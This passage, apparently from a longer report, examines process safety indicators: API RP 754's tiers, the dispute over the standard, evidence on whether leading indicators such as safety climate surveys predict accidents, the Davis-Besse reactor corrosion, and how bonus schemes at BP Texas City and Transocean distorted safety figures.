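Tier 3 is for events in which something went wrong but a barrier stopped it, or in which the harm was too small for Tier 2. API gives four typical examples:

- The pressure, temperature or level in a piece of equipment goes outside its safe operating limits.
- An inspection or test finds a tank, pipe or vessel outside acceptable limits, for instance because corrosion has thinned its wall.
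- A safety system has to act, as when a relief valve opens.
- Material escapes in a quantity below the Tier 2 threshold.

Most of the warnings at Texas City before 2005 were of this kind. If BP had set a safe limit for the level in the tower and followed RP 754, it could have counted each startup in which the liquid rose above the gauge's range as a Tier 3 event.

Tier 4 indicators track the work that keeps barriers in order. API's examples include hazard studies completed, corrective actions closed, training finished on schedule, procedures kept accurate, and safety-critical equipment inspected. Others cover work permits, the repair of deficient equipment, emergency drills, worker fatigue, and the safety reviews that should come before a plant change or startup. Most Tier 4 indicators are what Hopkins calls activity measures, which show whether people did the checks. Tier 3 includes the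 faults that tests and unexpected events reveal.

Companies that follow RP 754 must use indicators in all four tiers, but they choose and define their own for Tiers 3 and 4. API (2012) defended this approach at the CSB's hearing. Organizations can compare themselves only on indicators with precise common definitions, and API argued that releases, injuries and fires can be defined this way at any plant. But refineries and chemical plants run very different processes, from simple blending to reactions that give off intense heat, so they need different barriers and different ways to monitor them.

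The argument is convincing for many Tier 3 indicators. A plant that sets narrow limits on a reactor's temperature might record 300 excursions a year, while a plant with wide limits records 20. The first plant may well be safer, but a published comparison would make it look worse and give it a reason to widen its limits. The argument is weaker for some Tier 4 indicators, such as the share of corrective actions completed on time. That share has little to do with a plant's chemistry, and an industry could agree on what counts as an action and who may extend a deadline.

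The tier also determines who sees the figures. Each company must report its Tier 1 and Tier 2 events publicly every year, directly or through a body such as a trade association. Each site must give its employees and their representatives its figures for all four tiers, and must make a summary of its Tier 1 and Tier 2 events available to the local community. It may also share its Tier 3 and Tier 4 figures with the community, but API does not collect them.

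Some sites have gone further than RP 754 requires. By 2012 the Texas City refinery had a program, run largely by union representatives, that tracked overdue inspections, demands on safety systems and the completion of follow-up actions from investigations. An investigator at the CSB hearing presented it as a model for other refineries.

### The unions leave, and the CSB objects

The committee that wrote RP 754 lost its union members on August 4, 2009, eight months before publication. The United Steelworkers walked out, and *ANSI / API RP 754* (Keim, 2012) lists the Teamsters and the International Chemical Workers Union Council as withdrawing the same day.

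The main complaint, from Steelworkers' vice-president Gary Beevers, was that 22 oil companies had one vote each while the workers had three in all (Dittrick, 2009, *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API*). Keim's list of the committee differs, with 11 refiners, two chemical companies, five associations and one engineering firm, but it also has only three labor members. Beevers also objected that API had kept environmental and public interest groups off the committees.

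The other major disagreement was over public reporting. The union wanted companies to publish all safety failures so that people living near refineries would know about them. It also wanted limits on overtime in a companion standard on fatigue. According to IndustriALL's *Steelworkers Say US Oil Industry Tainting Safety-Practice Standards* (2009), the union was angry about API's claim that refineries had lower injury rates than other manufacturers, because the figures excluded contract workers such as the 15 people who died at Texas City.

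API replied that it had followed ANSI's procedures, as the CSB had asked, and accused the union of "trying to silence the voices of other stakeholders" to help its position in national wage bargaining. It also said that no single overtime limit would suit every refinery. The published standard did address one of the union's concerns by counting contractors' hours and injuries along with everyone else's.

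The CSB reviewed RP 754 in 2012, and its board voted two to one to call API's response acceptable so far but keep the recommendation open. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* credits RP 754 with a useful framework, the inclusion of contractors and a firm requirement to report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. It also lists nine shortcomings. Several concern the makeup of the committee, which had no statisticians, regulators or community representatives. Another is weak protection for employees who report near misses.

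The most serious objection was that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events were too rare to reliably show whether safety had changed. The CSB had hired an expert to assess this, and Gomez (2012) presented the results in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*. A large refinery with 2,000 workers could expect one or two Tier 1 events a year, and about 80 percent of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. At many sites, the rate would have to at least double before the change could be distinguished from chance. Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators would supply more data, but without common definitions nobody could use them to compare sites.

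Gomez also listed failures that the public tiers leave out, including small fires that workers hold in check with jets of steam and losses of containment in which the controls worked as designed. These are arguably some of the most useful events to count, because the material has already escaped and only the remaining barriers prevent an accident.

API revised the standard twice before the CSB closed the recommendation in October 2022 as an "acceptable alternative action". The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) acknowledges that the committee never included the range of members the board had wanted, but accepts API's explanation that membership is voluntary. It says RP 754 provides leading and lagging indicators for public reporting, although both public tiers consist of releases that have already happened. It does not return to the problem of small numbers. In March 2023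 the CSB also closed the Steelworkers union's half of the recommendation. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) says the union did its part because it joined 10 of the committee's 11 meetings and calls before leaving.

### What the published rates show

In 2025, 92 American refineries with 94 percent of the country's refining capacity reported 77 Tier 1 events and 182 Tier 2 events to API. The rates were 0.0574 and 0.1356 per 200,000 hours worked. Because the rates vary so much from year to year, API prefers five-year averages, which were 0.0655 for Tier 1 and 0.1605 for Tier 2. It reports that these averages have fallen by 33 and 34 percent since 2012 and leveled off in recent years.

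The choice of starting point accounts for much of that decline. API's average for 2012 covers only two years, including 2011, the first year in the series, when the Tier 1 rate was 0.1232. The rate has not exceeded 0.1 since. If 2011 is left out, the Tier 1 rate fell by 13 percent and the Tier 2 rate by 21 percent between the five years from 2012 to 2016 and the five years from 2021 to 2025. The five-year Tier 1 rate reached its low of 0.0606 in 2020 and is now about 8 percent higher.

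The Tier 1 trend is also harder to interpret because the second edition, in 2016, raised the damage threshold for a Tier 1 fire from $25,000 to $100,000, which moved some fires into Tier 2. The combined rate for the two tiers avoids this problem because it still includes those fires. It fell by about 18 percent between the same two periods, from 0.277 to 0.226. With more than 1,500 events in each period, chance cannot plausibly explain that drop. The 13 percent decline in Tier 1 is much less certain, since it is only about twice the difference that chance typically produces, even before accounting for the new definition. The group of reporting refineries also changed, growing from 78 in 2012 to 92 in 2025.

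Year-to-year changes are even weaker evidence. Tier 1 events fell by 13, from 90 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but two such counts typically differ by about 13 through chance alone. API cautions that process safety events are rare, refineries are few, and yearly changes are not usually reliable signs of better or worse performance.

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) collects separate figures for drilling and production companies. Its Report 456 adopts the Tier 1 and Tier 2 definitions of RP 754 and applies them to offshore platforms and oil fields. Member companies submit the data voluntarily, and IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* cautions that the data may not represent the whole industry.

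Tier 1 counts at a single refinery are as small as the CSB feared. The 2025 total averages 0.84 Tier 1 events per refinery. If every refinery had that average and events were independent, about 43 percent would have no Tier 1 event in a given year. A refinery with twice the risk would still have none in about one year out of five, so a neighbor or regulator who looked only at one year's count could easily mistake it for a safe plant.

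API's public summary would not help that neighbor in any case, because it gives only national totals. In 2012, API expected to publish results by company, starting with the 2014 data. By 2024, its slides described one public page of key figures, a fuller report for participating companies, and a private comparison of each company with the industry.

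## Do leading indicators predict major accidents?

RP 754 has companies track failed tests, overdue inspections and small leaks in the belief that these figures get worse before a serious release. Few researchers have checked whether they do. Most published studies test a different leading indicator, employee surveys about how the company treats safety, against injuries, leaks and small fires. No one appears to have shown statistically that any leading indicator predicts disasters.

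### What a fair test requires

Researchers have to record an indicator before the outcome they want to predict. If employees fill in a survey the month after a fire, their answers partly reflect the fire.

The test also needs enough disasters. Suppose an indicator divides plants into a better and a worse half, and the worse half has twice the risk of a disaster. Researchers would need nearly 70 disasters to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the difference with the usual significance test. A hundred plants that each averaged one disaster every 50 years would take about 34 years to produce that many.

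An indicator can correlate with accidents across plants only because the plants differ in other ways, such as size or age. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, point out that larger sites have more incidents because more people work there, so they divided their incident counts by the number of employees. Similarly, old pipes leak more, and an old plant may also look neglected to its staff, so poor survey scores and leaks could occur together even if neither caused the other.

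Most of the studies report results as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no linear relationship, and a negative value here means sites with better scores had fewer incidents. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so with a correlation of −0.24, scores account for about 6 percent of the variation in incidents. A study needs about 130 sites to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that weak. The studies of leaks, fires and reactor shutdowns described below each compared between 28 and 63 sites or departments.

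### Leaks as stand-ins for disasters

Because disasters are rare, researchers study *precursor events*, which are minor failures of the kind that can lead to a major accident. Norway's offshore regulator has built a monitoring program around them, known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP. It counts events such as oil and gas leaks, well-control problems and ships on a collision course with a platform. Companies also report how often barriers such as gas detectors fail when tested, and offshore workers answer a long questionnaire about their working conditions and the risks they perceive. *Årsaksforhold og tiltak knyttet til hydrokarbonlekkasjer på norsk sokkel* (Hauge, Mostue and Kongsvik, 2011), a chapter in the program's 2010 report, examines why leaks happen and what companies can do about them.

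Røed, Vinnem and Nistov studied the causes of Norwegian offshore leaks faster than 0.1 kilograms a second between 2008 and 2011. A flammable gas leak at that rate would reach RP 754's outdoor Tier 2 threshold of 50 kilograms after about eight minutes. It would not reach the Tier 1 threshold of 500 kilograms, because only 360 kilograms would escape in an hour. But a leak of 0.5 kilograms a second that lasted one minute would exceed the Norwegian limit and release only 30 kilograms, too little for either American tier. A limit on the rate captures short, fast leaks, which can form a flammable cloud before the air dilutes the gas.

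A study of leaks covers only part of the path to a disaster:

Expected disasters = number of leaks × probability that a leak becomes a disaster

Suppose a platform has 10 leaks a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, so the expected number of disasters is 0.010 a year. Managers then move maintenance staff from the gas detectors to the pumps. Leaks fall by a fifth, to eight a year, but the chance that each becomes a disaster doubles to one in 500. The expected number of disasters therefore rises by 60 percent, to 0.016 a year.

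The number of leaks is a good proxy for the risk of disaster only if the chance that a leak escalates stays roughly constant or rises and falls with the number of leaks. That is plausible where general neglect affects pumps and detectors alike. The proxy also covers only disasters that begin with a leak, which excludes a ship hitting a platform. Røed and colleagues add that a company cannot learn what to fix from a leak count, because the count doesn't show why the leaks occurred.

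### Employee surveys, leaks and fires

*Safety climate* is what employees say in surveys about how safety is treated in practice. Psychologists widely accept that these surveys measure climate, according to *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne, Véchot and Ashraf, 2023), but companies often call them measures of safety culture, meaning the values and assumptions that people in the company share.

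The most encouraging results come from the North Sea. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik and colleagues, 2011) compared survey answers from 2,188 employees of one oil and gas company with leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse scores had more leaks in the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. But with only 28 installations, a correlation must be at least about 0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so small studies that find a relationship tend to overestimate its strength.

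Larger Norwegian data sets provide weaker support for the same conclusion. Early attempts to connect the regulator's data were inconclusive, but a more extensive regression analysis in 2010 found significant correlations between leaks and safety climate. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues later analyzed 49,500 responses from eight rounds of surveys between 2001 and 2015, and found "some support" for the idea that safety climate and working conditions predict leaks and spills.

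In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) tested process safety more directly. In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer rated 12 statements, two of them from the Baker Panel's survey of BP's refineries. The researchers compared each site's average ratings with its spills, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after. The best predictor was the statement "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". Sites that rated it higher tended to have fewer minor fires in the following year (correlation −0.44) and fewer of the more serious class of spills and releases (−0.42).

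Most of the other statements predicted little. One was about whether operators could take corrective action, including a shutdown, when safety devices failed. Although this is central to process safety, the ratings' correlations with incidents ranged only from −0.06 to 0.13. Payne and colleagues suggest that the correlations were weak because such ratings were high at nearly every site and so varied little. Incidents in the worst category, which included property damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyze.

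The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Of the 288 correlations the study reports, 15 are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14. All 15 have the expected sign and nine involve housekeeping, which would not usually happen by chance, so the housekeeping result may well be real. But a few sites had most of the incidents, and one large, untidy site could affect many of the correlations at once. The researchers do not appear to have adjusted the incident counts for site size.

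Bergman and colleagues made that adjustment in a study of 42 chemical sites in 12 countries. The study probably used the same company's survey. They matched 7,467 responses to more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before and the two years after. They then recalculated the relationship between survey scores and incidents using one month of incidents, two months, three months and so on. Survey scores predicted the more severe incidents for only three months. By the fourth month, the survey had "basically no predictive power", Bergman said in a press release quoted in Safety and Health Magazine's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*.

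If the relationship had stayed equally strong, it should have become easier to detect as incidents accumulated. It disappeared instead, which suggests that conditions at the sites had changed, although the early peak could also be due to chance, given how many time windows were compared. If the finding holds elsewhere, a company that surveys its staff once a year has out-of-date scores for nine months of each year.

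In the most recent test, departments with better process safety survey scores tended to have more process safety events. Payne, Véchot and Ashraf surveyed 748 people in 36 departments of an oil and gas company in the Middle East in late 2018 and early 2019, and compared the scores with 940 events between 2009 and 2020. The pattern held in all 12 years, but the correlations were significant only for 2010, 2011 and 2013. In the two years after the survey, they were 0.20 and 0.15.

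Payne and colleagues suggest that departments with many early events improved afterwards and that employees noticed, but that would not explain why the sign stayed the same in 2019 and 2020. A simpler explanation is that the departments did very different work. No more than 13 of them had any safety event in a given year. The statements behind the significant correlations were mostly about toolbox talks, which are short safety briefings before a job. Departments that run equipment hold these talks and also have leaks, while an accounting department may have neither. If so, the study mainly measured which departments handle dangerous materials, and it is weak evidence for or against safety climate.

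All these studies also depend on employees answering carefully. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys*, an analysis of 110,014 responses from U.S. naval aircrew, found substantial non-random response bias.

### Safety culture at American nuclear plants

Nuclear plants offer a better test because they do similar work and report many of the same figures. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a summer 2010 survey of 63 sites, or 97 percent of those operating in the United States. Morrow and Barnes worked for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Koves for an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. An average of about 46 people per site responded. The table shows the correlations between a site's overall survey score and some of its results in 2010 and 2011,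 with "n.s." meaning not statistically significant.

| Outcome | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings about how the plant identifies and fixes problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
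| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.30 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
| Rate of injuries that limited or prevented work | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) |

The overall score was significantly correlated with six of the full study's 11 outcomes in 2010 and seven in 2011. The injury rate was the only outcome without a significant correlation in either year. This fits the evidence that injuries and process accidents have largely different causes, although the injury rate's 2011 correlation was close to statistical significance.

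The results are weaker as predictions. A correlation of −0.27 with the next year's emergency shutdowns accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation between sites. The survey predicted staff reports to the NRC much better. Morrow and colleagues found that the survey's nine themes together accounted for 48 percent of the variation in these reports in 2011. With 63 sites, nine sets of random scores would account for about 15 percent. But an employee who tells a survey that colleagues overlook problems may also be the one who contacts the NRC, so the two measures partly overlap.

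Lasting differences between plants may explain some of the rest. Suppose the number of shutdowns at a site has a correlation of 0.6 from one year to the next. If a survey reflected only current conditions and had a correlation of −0.37 with shutdowns in 2010, its correlation with shutdowns in 2011 would be about −0.22, close to the −0.27 in the table. Morrow and colleagues did not control for the previous year's shutdowns, so the survey may add little to what a manager could predict from those alone.

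### Do poor scores come before accidents or after them?

A poor safety climate could cause accidents, because people who think managers care mainly about production will take more shortcuts. An accident could also lower safety climate scores, because it shows staff that their workplace is dangerous. A third factor, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, could both lower the scores and cause accidents.

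The best evidence on the order of events concerns injuries. It comes from *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of several studies to give a more precise estimate. According to Morrow and colleagues, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, based on only six studies. Researchers had often compared a climate survey with injuries that happened before it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated these studies from those in which the survey came first, and found that injuries predicted an organization's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. When the survey came first, the average correlation was −0.24 across 11 studies.

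An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) found the opposite, with stronger correlations when the survey came first (about −0.33) than when the injuries came first (−0.22). Beus and colleagues argue that her result is hard to interpret because she mixed studies of individual employees with studies of whole groups. Neither comparison is reliable, because so few studies put the survey first. The research on leaks is also inconclusive, since Kongsvik and colleagues, and Payne and colleagues in 2010, found relationships in both directions.

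Repeated surveys of the same workplaces would be more informative, because researchers could see whether scores fall before accidents rise. Neal and Griffin (2006) came close to this design by surveying work groups twice and using five years of accident records. Scores from the second year were related to accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth, and accidents had no direct relationship with later scores. Bergman and colleagues describe these results as hard to explain.

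A survey can warn of accidents without measuring their cause, just as a thermometer can reveal an infection. But if the survey doesn't measure a cause, managers would gain nothing by trying to raise the score. And if the score only reflects leaks that have already happened, managers could count the leaks instead. The most useful test would be whether scores predict future leaks among sites that have had the same number in the past. Neither the study of 62 manufacturing sites nor the study of nuclear plants ran this test.

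### The missing test of Tiers 3 and 4

The most direct test of RP 754 would compare measures in Tiers 3 and 4, such as overdue inspections, with later releases in Tiers 1 and 2, but no such test seems to have been published. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, traces the four-tier pyramid to Heinrich's triangle and writes that the linear relationship it implies "has never been proven valid" for process safety. Swuste and colleagues expected a logical connection between leading and lagging indicators but concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated one.

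The obstacle to closing this gap is the lack of comparable Tier 3 and Tier 4 figures, not the rarity of Tier 1 events. If an indicator divided American refineries into two halves with equal working hours, and the worse half's true rate of Tier 1 events was twice as high, the 77 events of 2025 would probably be enough to show it. Five years of events would probably be enough to show a 50 percent difference.

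Individual plants can test whether maintaining a barrier predicts how well it performs. Mazri favors the approach of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which pairs each barrier's maintenance with its performance. A plant could check whether relief valves with overdue inspections fail more often when tested. It would get results much sooner this way than by tracking explosions. The tests would show whether inspections keep valves working, but not how much the valves reduce the risk of a disaster, which also depends on the other barriers.

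### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, during a refueling shutdown at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water had been seeping through the cracks for years. Boric acid in the water, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's thin stainless steel lining still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

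The plant's official indicators were green at the time. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000, plant owners report quarterly figures on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, backup systems, cooling water leaks and emergency drills. The NRC gives each figure a color. Green means performance is within the expected range, while white, yellow and red mean increasingly serious departures from it. For example, the indicator for unplanned shutdowns turns white above three per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, yellow above six and red above 25.

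Inspectors' findings also get colors, based on how much the problem adds to the estimated risk of reactor core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million per year, and red means more than one in 10,000. The indicators and findings together place a plant in one of five columns. As Morrow and colleagues describe it, plants in the first column get routine oversight, and those further along face extra inspections and eventually an order to shut down.

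The leak indicator could easily miss the danger at Davis-Besse. It compared leakage from *known* sources with the legal limit and stayed green up to half that limit. Nobody had traced the water escaping through the nozzle, so it counted as unidentified leakage, which operators measured separately and which stayed below its own limit of one gallon a minute. The other indicators were no better suited to the problem, because a reactor with a corroded lid can run normally, and its staff can do well in drills, until the lid fails.

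There were other warnings. Rust-colored particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff replaced them every day or two. Boric acid repeatedly coated the air coolers inside the reactor building. A photograph from the 2000 refueling shutdown showed rust-red deposits running down from the lid. Like the abnormal cold at Longford, these signs were too unusual for anyone to have made them indicators. In 2001 the NRC became concerned about cracked nozzles at similar plants and wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of the year, but the owner persuaded it to wait until February.

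The NRC eventually rated the problem red, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The agency's most direct remedy was to order more thorough inspections of vessel lids at similar plants. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, the agency also strengthened its ability to detect possible weaknesses in safety culture during inspections and changed its oversight starting in 2006.

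Under the system that Morrow and colleagues describe, inspectors can label a finding with its main underlying cause, such as poor decisions or failure to fix known problems. If at least four findings in 12 months have the same label, the NRC considers whether the plant is doing enough about a wider problem. This lets the NRC use small findings that would each be green on their own. But the system works only if inspectors recognize problems, and at Davis-Besse they had missed the significance of the corrosion.

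One failure does not show that the colors are useless. In 2010 the average site's position was 1.29 on the five-column scale, so most were in the first column. Suppose 80 of 100 plants are in that column, and each of the other 20 is three times as likely to have a serious accident as a plant in the first column. The ratings would be quite informative, yet 57 percent of serious accidents would happen at plants in the best column. The NRC can reasonably use such indicators to decide where to send extra inspectors, but a good rating does not prove that a plant is safe.

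### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for leading indicators is strongest when the outcome least resembles a major accident. Across many studies, safety climate is modestly related to injuries, but its relationship with leaks, fires and reactor shutdowns is less certain. Indicators such as failed tests and overdue inspections measure safety barriers most directly. They have the best engineering rationale, but almost no published statistical evidence supports them.

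| Indicator | Outcome | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate surveys | Later injuries | Moderate. Meta-analyses agree on a modest relationship, but the direction of cause is uncertain. |
| Safety climate surveys | Later leaks, spills and small fires | Weak to moderate. Most offshore and chemical studies found some relationship. Bergman and colleagues found that it faded within months for more severe incidents, and the test in the Middle East found none in the expected direction. |
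| Safety culture surveys at nuclear plants | Shutdowns and regulatory problems a year later | Weak to moderate. The evidence is one study of 63 sites that did not control for past performance. |
| Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures | Tier 1 and Tier 2 releases | Untested in published research, though the engineering case is good. |
| Leaks and other precursor events | Disasters | Strong causal reasoning for disasters that begin this way, but no direct statistical test. |
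| The NRC's color-coded indicators | Severe hidden damage to a reactor | Poor for damage that no indicator measures, as at Davis-Besse. |

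## What happens when pay and praise depend on an indicator?

An indicator that tracks danger well may stop doing so once people's pay depends on it, because they can often improve the figure without making the plant safer. But busy managers tend to neglect a figure that affects nobody's pay. BP had both problems at Texas City.

### BP's bonuses

Most of the refinery's workforce received an annual bonus. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, cost performance determined half of it and safety a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the formula's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which excluded deaths. Senior managers had personal performance contracts, in which health, safety and environmental measures usually counted for less than 20 percent. The contracts included deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but neither they nor the bonus formula included process safety. A relief valve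 test therefore added to costs and improved no other figure in the bonus formula.

Bonuses at the refinery once depended on at least one process safety measure, the closure rate, which is the share of agreed corrective actions completed by their due date. BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. The rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the site's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. The timing fits, but BP was also pressing the refinery to cut spending in those years. Staff may also have marked unfinished work as complete to protect their bonuses, in which case part of the fall would reflect more accurate records. Only a fresh inspection of the actions marked complete could have separated these explanations.

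Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, two of them from burns by hot water and steam. The injury rate still improved, and BP's vice-president for refining raised the site's bonus scores. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery thanked supervisors for the safety efforts that had led to the higher payouts. He added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". A BP safety executive told the Board that the company's leaders had considered intervening at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

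### How a figure can improve while safety does not

The simplest way to lower an incident count is to leave incidents unreported. In March 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured at Texas City and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. BP's own investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes". A year later, one of the main risks listed in the site's safety plan was that people were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

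Bonuses were probably only part of the reason. In 2004 the refinery's managers introduced a policy of punishing willful rule-breaking. They called it "Just Culture", the name of James Reason's proposal for protecting people who report errors, and the head of the site spoke of creating a "culture of discipline". The policy exempted genuine mistakes, but employees told consultants they felt blamed when they got hurt. Someone who hides a near miss may be protecting a bonus, a job or a reputation, and the Board's evidence does not show how much each mattered.

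People can also report an event but put it in a milder category. If a worker with a sprained ankle spends two days at a desk instead of at home, the case drops out of the lost-time count, although the injury is the same. *Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) describes interviews with 48 employees of a multinational energy company. Part of their bonus depended on the company's recordable injury rate and part on its releases of hazardous material. Many thought the bonus made people less likely to report incidents and more likely to reclassify them as less serious. Reclassification also took up time that staff could have spent on safety. It is reasonable to correct a mistaken category, but the figures become misleading when nearly all borderline cases are decided in the way that increases the bonus.

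A third kind of distortion affects activity measures, which show whether people did the required checks. Consultants who surveyed Texas City just before the explosion found a "check the box" habit, in which people completed the form and then stopped thinking about the risk. The Board found several examples in the events that led to the explosion:

- Staff had checked off the safety analysis for placing trailers near the unit without doing any significant hazard analysis.
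- They had checked off the overfilling of the tower as a scenario that was not credible.
- They had marked an outdated startup procedure as up to date.
- During the startup itself, they checked off critical steps that nobody had completed.

None of these checks was in the bonus formula, so the habit can persist without a financial incentive. A manager can sustain it by looking only at the completed forms.

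Even honest figures can do harm if people work on what the company counts at the expense of what it doesn't. In 2004, under an expanded program to correct unsafe behavior, Texas City employees recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, but the program did not usually examine process safety. The consultants heard that managers focused more on individual injuries because these "counted" for or against them while they were in charge. The site's leadership changed so often that managers could reasonably expect neglected equipment not to fail until someone else had the job.

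### Transocean's "best year in safety"

On April 20, 2010, an explosion and fire on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, off the coast of Louisiana, killed 11 people. Oil and gas then flowed uncontrolled from the Macondo well, which BP operated. The drilling contractor Transocean owned the rig and employed nine of the dead. In its report to shareholders the following spring, Transocean claimed "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", as measured by two statistics that helped determine its executives' bonuses.

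Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that after wide press coverage the executives promised their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that the statistics left out the 11 deaths. But in a letter to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which had asked for an explanation, Transocean (2011) described formulas that do include deaths. These formulas still give a catastrophe very little weight.

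Safety determined 25 percent of the executives' target bonus, and cash flow determined 50 percent. Half of the safety portion depended on the recordable injury rate. Transocean's version counts a death as one case, the same as an injury that needs more than first aid. The other half depended on a severity rate:

Severity rate = (total severity points × 200,000) / hours worked

Managers gave each incident points for the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. This improves on an injury rate because a heavy tool that falls from a height and narrowly misses someone can score as many points as one that kills. But the scale stops at 30, so an incident that could kill everyone on a rig would score no more than a falling tool that could kill one person.

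A rough calculation shows how little the blowout could affect these figures. It assumes that Transocean's employees worked 40 million hours that year, as a workforce of 20,000 would. The company's injury rate of 0.74 would represent 148 cases, and the nine deaths would account for 0.045 of the rate, as much as nine recordable sprains. Scoring each death separately would add 270 points and raise the severity rate by 1.35, while scoring the blowout as a single incident would raise it by only 0.15. The severity rate for the year was 35.4, comfortably better than the target of 38.0.

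Transocean's injury rate narrowly missed its target of 0.73. Under the formula, the two results together earned 115 percent of the target payout for safety. With about 148 cases, chance typically moves the count up or down by 12, enough to change the injury-rate payout from 100 percent of target to roughly 80 or 140 percent. A few doubtful decisions could also have changed the payout, since reclassifying two cases would have met the target. There is no evidence that anyone at Transocean did this.

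The board committee that set executive pay overrode part of the formula. On the chief executive's recommendation, it paid nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths. It left the payout for the severity rate in place, so the executives received 67.4 percent of the target amount for safety and 44.8 percent of their target bonus overall. A year earlier, after fatal accidents in four regions of the world, the same committee had canceled the executives' bonuses. Discretion can correct a bad formula, but here the executives received a larger bonus in the year of the blowout than in the year before.

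In January 2007, more than three years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Baker Panel had advised BP to count its fires, explosions and releases and to make pay depend partly on process safety. Its report concerned BP's American refineries, but the panel intended it for other companies too. The CSB (2016) investigated the blowout and found that individual performance plans at BP lacked process safety metrics and that Transocean's bonuses focused too little on process safety, although Transocean had recognized that it needed process safety indicators. According to EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*, BP officials had recently told investigators that they were developing a more comprehensive set of offshore indicators.

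The panel's advice had evidently not spread far beyond the refineries by 2010, even within BP. These findings don't show whether the refineries had followed it. BP said it had learned from the blowout and taken steps to improve safety throughout its operations. Transocean responded that the investigators had recognized its "ongoing commitment to personal safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

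Better measures were available. CSB's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012) suggests counting kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into a well, and tracking how crews respond to them. A kick that the crew fails to control can become a blowout, so these measures reflect the danger much more directly than minor injuries such as sprained ankles do.

### Should process safety affect pay?

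The Baker Panel recommended that a significant part of refinery managers' and supervisors' total pay depend on meeting process safety goals. It made a similar recommendation for the variable pay of other workers. The case for doing so is strong at a company like BP, where senior managers told their subordinates what they wanted mainly through performance contracts. The contracts covered profit, costs and injuries, so a manager could reasonably conclude that process safety mattered less than any of these.

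In the second half of *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins agrees that pay should depend partly on process safety. He points out that the refinery's rising count of releases was a critical indicator but did not matter to BP. He is also struck by how well the injury bonus seemed to work. Safety made up only a tenth of the workforce's bonus, and no one person could noticeably affect the result, yet the site's reported injury rate was far below the industry average.

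His explanation is that a bonus is also a form of praise. The most senior executives earn so much from their shares that a safety bonus can hardly matter to them financially, but it can affect their pride and reputation. A second explanation is that the injury bonus mainly reduced how many injuries were reported. Hopkins is careful to call the low rate a "reported" one, and the site admitted that incidents went unreported, so this explanation is hard to dismiss.

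For *Do incentives work?* (2014), Maslen and Hopkins looked for evidence beyond BP by interviewing and observing managers at 11 oil and gas, petrochemical, pipeline and mining companies. The research also became part of the book *Risky Rewards*. They argue that incentives appeal to the need for approval and the wish to make a recognized contribution, and so affect priorities even though many people are uncomfortable with the idea that money affects safety decisions. They conclude that if companies pay managers for financial results, they must also pay them for preventing major accidents.

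A company could also satisfy this conditional conclusion by paying less for financial results. At Texas City, reducing the half of the bonus that depended on costs would have eased the pressure to cut maintenance without creating a new figure that people could distort.

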